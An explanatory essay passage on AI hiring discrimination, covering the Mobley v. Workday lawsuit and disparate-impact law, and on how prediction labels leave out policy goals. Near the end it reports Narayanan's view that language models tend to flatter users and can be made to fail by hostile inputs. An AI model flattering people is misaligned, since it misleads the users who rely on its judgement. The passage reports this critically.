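These experiments test language models directly, but most applicants encounter them, or older screening software, inside commercial products. The leading court case concerns one such product. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort applications. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him, once within an hour and once for the job he was already doing as a contractor. He says this happened because the screening discriminates by race, age and disability. The rejection within an hour suggests automation, but a simple filter for a required qualification could be just as fast.

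The judge, Rita Lin, has decided which claims may go ahead. She has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The Leadership Conference summarises her earlier rulings, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the June 2026 one:

- In July 2024 she ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination for lack of signs of intent, but allowed the claims of indirect discrimination.
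- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim.
- In July 2025 she ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on features to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.
- On 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that gaps in someone's employment history can act as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

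Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology considers only job qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It says employers configure the features and make the decisions. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a challenged feature as from 112 that had. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

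The comparison between employers would be a strong argument if it covered everyone who applied. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employer they applied to. Testing the claim would require comparing how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and off. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. The lack of age records may protect the company, just as the lack of race and sex records has protected lenders.

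Court filings also mention about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Recruiters use the same platform, so this figure is not a count of rejections by AI.

### How US law treats a disparity nobody intended

Indirect discrimination became part of American employment law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, which excluded Black workers far more often than white ones and had no proven connection with doing the work. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. A case has three steps:

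1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

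Federal agencies have used the 80% benchmark for the first step since 1978. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the benchmark and counts as evidence of a disparity. The benchmark is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues point out that nobody has shown 80% to be a better dividing line than 70% or 90%.

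The third step matters most for software, because a developer can often build several models that are about equally accurate but produce different disparities between groups. Upstart, an American company that uses AI for student loans, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found no proxies for race, but it did find that the model approved Black applicants less often and that changing the model would narrow the gap. Upstart declined to make the changes, saying they would make the model less accurate. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice and believed a court would require the changes.

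In American law, a claim of direct discrimination normally requires proof of intent. A language model that rejects a CV because of the applicant's name treats otherwise identical applicants differently, which looks like direct discrimination. But the employer may not know, and the developer may have tried to prevent it, so the applicant may have to rely on the disparity in outcomes instead. British and EU law avoid much of this problem because direct discrimination there does not depend on motive.

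### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

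An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so Title VII still contains the three-step test. Private applicants can still use it, as the progress of Mobley's case since the order shows, but they have lost the EEOC's help. Applicants often do not know that an employer used AI, whereas the EEOC can demand records covering everyone who applied.

### State law and the EU's rules

Some states have continued to act. In July 2025 the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million after Massachusetts alleged that its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. The state also criticised the company for training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and not testing them for disparities. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Connecticut's SB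 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. An audit must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but an employer may keep using a tool with a large gap after publishing the audit's results. The audits do not have to cover age or disability, both at issue in Mobley's case.

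The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Besides the duties on data, documentation and logs described earlier, developers must check that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Employers must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants about its use. Developers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were to begin in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, like those for benefit systems.

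Europe's discrimination laws apply in the meantime. Evidence such as a large difference in selection rates can shift the burden of proof to the employer, as happened to Meta in the Dutch ruling on its job advertisements. The employer must then justify the practice.

### Should employers be liable without intent?

The Leadership Conference argues that if companies were liable only for intentional discrimination, most harm from automated systems would have no remedy. It cites SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants. The software led to the rejection of Mary Louis, a Black woman who had paid her rent without fail for 16 years. It ignored her housing voucher, although such vouchers pay about 73% of the rent on average. Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented among voucher holders, so the mistake hurt them most, whether or not anyone at SafeRent had thought about race. The company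 settled for nearly $2.3 million. Liability gives developers a reason to look for such mistakes before they sell a product, and a lawsuit can force a company to disclose records that applicants could not otherwise see.

By contrast, the executive order argues that groups can differ in their results for reasons an employer did not cause, and that the threat of a lawsuit pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. In 2004, for example, New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had unlawfully discriminated against the firefighters who had done well. Software makes this mistake easier to repeat, since a vendor can adjust a model until every group passes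 at the same rate, regardless of qualifications.

The three-step test answers part of this objection, because an employer is not liable for a disparity if the practice is necessary for the job and no better alternative exists. The court in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may design a fair test before anyone takes it. Correcting SafeRent's treatment of vouchers, for instance, required no decision based on any applicant's race. But the three-step test depends on courts being able to tell a necessary practice from a convenient one, and a nervous employer may aim for equal numbers to avoid an expensive trial.

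The objection is weakest where a paired test shows that changing only the name changes the result, because no difference in qualifications can explain the gap. It is stronger in a case like Mobley's, where the applicants differ in many ways and nobody has yet shown what the software contributed to their rejections.

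## 2018 to 2026: why a prediction leaves out the goals of those who decide

A system can treat every group alike and still pursue the wrong aim. From 2018 onwards, several researchers argued that this is a general problem with using predictions to make decisions about people, and that better data will not remove it. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. A fitting procedure needs one measurable label.
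2. Public bodies have several goals at once. People disagree about these goals, and nobody has ever stated some of them.
3. Someone therefore has to choose the label and decide how much each kind of error matters, which is a political choice.
4. A more accurate prediction of the chosen label cannot make that choice.

Nearly everyone agrees that a model needs a label. People disagree mainly about whether having to choose one is a drawback, since officials who decide without a model also trade off goals, often without admitting it.

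### How a goal turns into a label

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed this process inside a large American internet company, where one of them worked in the data science team for six months. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

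The staff had different ideas of what made a good lead. Some looked to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They settled on whether a dealer could finance the person, and planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to do so. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had accepted. The company had rough credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and its analysts believed that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team tried to predict who else had a score above 500. The company halted the project after the models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500.

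The staff had a practical reason for each substitution and did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of them. Yet the choice of label could have affected borrowers. With matching, CarCorp could have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who accepted such people, whereas with the cut-off it might not have sent her to any dealer. But matching would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while the cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they usually overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not call either label fairer, because that depends on which of these effects matters more.

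### What tests of a label can settle

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to software. Many American school districts, for example, rate teachers with a formula based on changes in their pupils' test scores. The formula assumes that test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective. A teacher who persuades a pupil not to drop out gets no credit unless the pupil's scores also rise.

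Some mismatches between a measure and its purpose are plain mistakes. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a month that began when she made her claim. If her employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could treat her as earning £2,000 a month and deny her benefits she needed.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises a series of tests that Jacobs and Wallach propose for such errors. They include checking whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of what it stands for, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and stays stable over time. Medical spending would have failed a comparison with patients' diagnoses. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn similar tests into questions about whether a prediction is a legitimate basis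 for a decision.

Testing can only compare a label with a goal people already agree on. If one official thinks good teachers raise marks and another thinks they keep pupils in school, testing cannot settle who is right. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes over fairness formulas, such as the one about COMPAS, are really disputes about what fairness means. They want people to argue about values openly, because mathematics makes the debate harder to follow for those the systems affect most.

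The gap between goal and label is common. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared the two in eight systems, including these four:

| System | Goal | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Finding people who will do a job well | Success after joining a firm, such as sales or staying for a year | Whom to interview or hire |
| Navigate | Preventing students from dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment the following autumn | Whom to offer help |
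| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Protecting children from maltreatment | Placement in foster care or repeated reports within two years | Which families to investigate |
| Velogica | Assessing life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whom to insure |

A firm that hires salespeople by predicted sales may get people who close deals but are rude to customers and colleagues, and its total sales may fall in the long run. More data on individual sales would not reveal this, because the harm would appear in other people's figures.

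### What a bail prediction leaves out

Bail decisions look well suited to prediction, since a judge has to guess what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm and estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Narayanan calls the study a landmark paper in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025).

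The researchers recognised that omitted payoff bias, described in the first section, could distort this comparison, because judges may have goals that the label leaves out, such as preventing violence in particular or treating races equally. The simulations suggested that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. This addresses the problem well for goals that can be measured in the data, but not for other goals.

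Suppose a judge has ten young defendants, each with a 40% risk of offending, and ten older ones, each with a 30% risk, and the jail has room for ten. If the judge follows an algorithm that ranks people by risk, she detains the young ones, and about three of the older ones offend. If she detains the older ones instead, about four of the young ones offend. Following the algorithm would cut crime by 25% without jailing more people.

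If the judge had misjudged the risks, this is a real improvement. But if she thought that young people were less to blame, the extra offence was a consequence of a goal she had chosen. The figures are the same in both cases. The second explanation is realistic, since Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores.

Kleinberg and other colleagues had earlier argued that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking one has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little good if the patient dies within a year. They estimated that giving lower-risk patients the operations that went to the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived.

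Wang and colleagues object that almost four patients would be refused on a wrong prediction for each one refused on a correct prediction. The label also does not account for how much an operation would help each patient or how much risk she is willing to take. The plan might still do more good than harm overall, since the operations would go to other people who need them, but the death rate alone cannot establish that. The patients would also have no say in the decision.

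Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the people at greatest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. Suppose one student is 90% likely to drop out because she is starting a company, and counselling would lower that to 88%. Another is 80% likely to drop out because he is failing his courses, and counselling would lower that to 50%. A dropout score ranks the first student higher, although counselling would help the second far more.

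Researchers can address this by predicting the effect of help instead of the outcome without it. Narayanan points to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Liu, Raji and colleagues, for an overview of such methods. These methods need experiments or extra assumptions, and some outcomes, such as loan repayment, can take years to observe. They answer part of the criticism of prediction, but a developer still has to decide which effect to measure.

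### Three policies for benefit errors

An invented benefits office shows why the choice remains. It wants to reduce errors in claims and has three policies to choose from:

- Policy 1 finds 80 errors and wrongly investigates 120 people.
- Policy 2 finds 60 errors and wrongly investigates 40 people.
- Policy 3 sends claimants letters of advice. It prevents 30 errors and investigates nobody.

Let w be the harm of one wrongful investigation, measured in errors. If w is 0.5, two wrongful investigations cancel out the benefit of finding one error. The value of a policy is then:

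value = errors found or prevented − w × people wrongly investigated

| w | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 56 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | −40 | 20 | 30 |

Policies 1 and 2 are equally good when 80 − 120w = 60 − 40w, which gives w = 0.25. Policy 1 is best when w is below 0.25. Policy 2 is best from 0.25 to 0.75, where its value has fallen to 30, and policy 3 is best above 0.75.

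Data cannot determine w. Records can show how long an investigation delayed someone's payments, and a survey can measure how anxious it made her, but neither can establish how much anxiety it is right to cause an honest person in order to find someone else's mistake. The fairness measure Amsterdam chose did not determine this either, because it concerned how to spread wrongful investigations between groups, not how many to accept.

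Better prediction changes the value of w at which another policy becomes best, but the choice still depends on w. If a new model let policy 1 find the same 80 errors while wrongly investigating 100 people, policy 1 would be best up to a w of 0.33. Only a model that never flagged anyone wrongly would make w irrelevant, and real fraud models are far from that accurate.

In the example, a prevented error also counts the same as one found later, which is a second, less obvious judgement. Prevention spares the claimant a debt, so an office might reasonably count it double. Policy 3 would then be worth 60, and policy 2 would never be the best choice. Policy 1 would be best when w is below about 0.17, and policy 3 when w is above that.

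A team that compared only fraud models would never consider policy 3, since every fraud model selects someone to investigate. Selbst and colleagues, whom Narayanan cites, call this omission the "framing trap", in which researchers set aside the institution around an algorithm to get a tidy technical problem. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Dutch human rights institute, similarly suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place, given what it costs to build and run a fraud model properly.

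### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on its aim

Suppose two councillors have to choose a policy for the benefits office. One thinks w is 0.1 and prefers policy 1, while the other thinks it is 1 and prefers policy 3. Both rank policy 2 second, so they can settle on it without discussing w.

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist whose account Narayanan summarises, argued in 1959 that officials normally compare a few specific policies rather than first ranking their values and then looking for the policy that serves them best. A policy counts as good if the people deciding can agree on it. Lindblom thought this approach unavoidable because he could not say how much he valued freedom against security except by choosing between policies that offered different amounts of each.

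Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, point out that machine learning disturbs this arrangement because it requires explicit objectives, which can expose hidden trade-offs. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, develops the idea in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. During the pandemic, a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it mainly wanted to save jobs or get its money back. To automate the decision, someone would have to choose one aim or give each a weight. Similarly, people can agree on sentencing guidelines while disagreeing about whether prison is meant to punish or rehabilitate. Coyle also cites England's calculated exam grades as a case of an unstated aim, although the minister had told Ofqual in writing to keep results similar to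 those of earlier years.

The problem is smaller where everyone wants the same thing. A bank and its customers both want to stop card fraud, and a doctor and her patient both want a correct diagnosis. It is also smaller for thresholds than for labels. The councillors could compare a fraud model's results at several thresholds and pick one, as they picked policy 2, without putting a number on w. But by the time they have results to compare, a developer has already chosen what the model predicts. As Narayanan warns, technical staff may make that choice for their own convenience, although in a public body they have no authority to do so.

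### A presumption against such systems

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The term covers COMPAS but not Franglen's program, which copied past decisions, or PredPol, which selected places.

The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, listed 47 such systems and examined eight in detail. They looked for seven flaws, including a gap between label and goal, the limits of predicting people's lives, and the lack of a real way to contest a decision. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer has justified it. The abstract of the 2024 journal version is milder. In it, Wang and colleagues write that concerns about these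 systems cause them to "fail on [their] own terms", meaning they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise.

The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, the researchers found only partial evidence on all seven counts, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. On the project's website, they also blame the Dutch childcare model for wrongly accusing 30,000 parents of fraud, although most of the damage came from the law and from how officials handled the claims. Several of the flaws also affect human decisions. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased, and judges who detain people on a hunch are also making predictions.

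Still, it is reasonable to make developers justify a system that can put someone in jail. Unlike a job applicant, who can usually try another employer, a defendant cannot go to another court. Wang and colleagues accept that less justification is needed when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would do serious harm.

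One proposed alternative is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Another is to rank categories of people instead of individuals, as the United States did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Older people had priority because they were more likely to die. Health workers had priority partly because of their exposure and partly in recognition of the dangers they had faced, and other essential workers because they kept the economy running. A ranking by risk of death would have left out most of these reasons. The public could also understand the list and argue about it.

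A different label would have produced a very different order of priority. According to a study Narayanan cites, giving scarce vaccines to the most socially active people would save vastly more lives than giving them to the oldest. He notes that this policy could reward risk-taking and would conflict with a duty to protect the frail.

### Who comes first when there is not enough

Categories have weaknesses of their own, since well-organised groups can lobby for a higher place. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, which Moon and Guha (2026) presented at a conference on fairness in June, shows that the way an agency uses its categories also matters. They compare two methods. With a strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. With weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the supply. If there are B places and category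 i has n people and a share s, each person's chance is:

chance = s × B / n, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose 200 people in families and 800 single adults need housing, and there are 50 places. If families come strictly first, each person in a family has a 25% chance of a place and each single adult has none. If families get 70% of the places and single adults get 30%, each person in a family has a 17.5% chance and each single adult has about a 1.9% chance.

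Moon and Guha applied both methods to shelter figures from a large North American city, assuming that only 5% of the people there would get housing. Refugees were more often in families than other people were. If families strictly came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get housing, giving refugees a 26% better chance. With a 70/30 split, the advantage would fall to 13%. Neither method uses refugee status, and both treat everyone within a category alike.

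An official may see a gap of 1.1 percentage points as negligible, while someone waiting for a home may care more that others have a chance a quarter better than hers. The relative gap is largest when places are scarcest, which is also when agencies are most likely to turn to ranking. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether families should come first, and that question can't be settled with more accurate data on the applicants. The researchers chose the 70/30 split arbitrarily, so the example shows how the two methods behave, not what any city should do.

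The number of places is a choice as well. Narayanan describes work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping more people than on predicting more accurately who needs help most.

### The case for making trade-offs explicit

Officials who decide without a model also act as if w had some value, but outsiders cannot easily find out what it is. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that algorithms can improve on this because using one forces an institution to be specific about what it wants, which makes trade-offs between competing values visible and easier to check.

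Police in Durham, England, for example, used a tool that Manley (2020) describes in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous" errors, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence, than to "cautious" ones, such as holding someone who would not have reoffended. As a result, the tool made about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. People can object to that ratio if they think it is too high or too low, but it would be very hard to work out the same figure for a police officer.

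Manley recommends that designers always state and justify these weights, even when they are equal, because choosing equal weights is also a policy decision. But publishing the weights helps only if outsiders can examine the rest of the system. The Durham police also had to change their tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, a problem that the weights did not reveal.

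Coyle replies that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and that openness about aims cannot create trust in institutions that people have reason to distrust. Her defence of vagueness is convincing for business loans, where the parties to the compromise mostly bear its consequences. It is weaker for bail and benefit investigations, where leaving an aim unstated may help politicians agree, but defendants and claimants bear the consequences. They had no part in the agreement and cannot challenge a trade-off that is hidden from them.

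### Adding the missing goals

A developer can also build further goals into the model. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness has good reason to judge a model by a weighted sum of the two:

value = a × accuracy + (1 − a) × fairness

Suppose model A scores 0.85 for accuracy and 0.70 for fairness, and model B scores 0.80 and 0.90. Model A is better only if a, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.8. The formula prevents an institution from praising accuracy in one case and fairness in the next without saying why. Someone still has to choose a and the measure of fairness.

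A developer could instead set a fixed condition, such as selecting equal numbers of men and women, and make the model as accurate as possible while meeting it. Weerts objects that there are "a billion ways to achieve that", many of which do not serve the purpose of equality. For example, an employer could meet the condition by filling half its shortlist with women picked at random, but the best-qualified women would be no better off than under a biased system. Developers can still use such conditions, but this objection is a reason to choose them carefully.

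### Letting affected people choose

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure something very close to w. In a survey that Narayanan describes, they asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

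This is a better basis for a threshold than a developer's guess. But respondents imagined both harms happening to themselves, while in reality defendants go to jail and other people are spared the crime. The method also assumes that people can trade away a year of freedom, which anyone who thinks detention without conviction is wrong in principle would reject. An average can hide such disagreement. The two councillors' values average 0.55, which points to policy 2, although neither thinks it is the best policy.

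The computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed a way to avoid averaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, a system would calculate several solutions and present them as a menu with their trade-offs. A medical system might offer one treatment that maximises a patient's lifespan, another that minimises her suffering and a third that minimises cost. This fits Lindblom's observation that people discover what they value by comparing specific options.

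A menu could let claimants' representatives choose between policies 1 and 2 without training in statistics. But whoever draws up the menu still has great influence, and the people consulted may want something that is not on it, as when Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted no fraud model at all.

### Giving a language model the goal in words

A language model seems to avoid this problem, because an official can describe several goals in ordinary language without choosing a label to predict. She might ask it to select claims for checking but avoid troubling honest people without good reason. The model can also use facts that the database has no column for, such as a letter explaining that the claimant was in hospital.

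That could improve on rigid rules, which fail in cases their authors did not foresee. Narayanan recounts how a Facebook moderator could not get a racist post removed because the picture and the caption each complied with the rules and only the combination was offensive. A good caseworker learns from such a case what the rule is for, whereas a conventional model keeps applying the same boundary until someone retrains it.

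But the official's instruction does not contain w. If the language model recommends policy 2 from the three in the example, it has in effect counted each wrongful investigation as between 0.25 and 0.75 of an error. That value came from the model's training, not from anyone at the benefits office, and different wording in the instruction might change it, as adding a company description changed the hiring recommendations in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The official could tell the model to count each wrongful investigation as half an error, but then she would be making the political choice herself.

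An agency could at least measure the value that a language model's recommendations imply. It could give the model thousands of invented choices between policies with different numbers of errors and wrongful investigations, and note where the recommendation switches from one policy to another. Repeating the test with different wording would show how stable the value is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that people use as judges, and those tests would also suit this purpose.

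In August 2025, Narayanan thought language models were not ready to replace officials. Hostile inputs could make them fail, they could seem to understand a policy better than they did, and their answers tended to flatter users. Better models may overcome these faults. His concern about authority is harder to meet, because even a model that interpreted every instruction correctly would have to fill in the weights on competing goals that its instructions left out. Voters can remove councillors who set those weights badly, but they have no such power over the company that trained the model.
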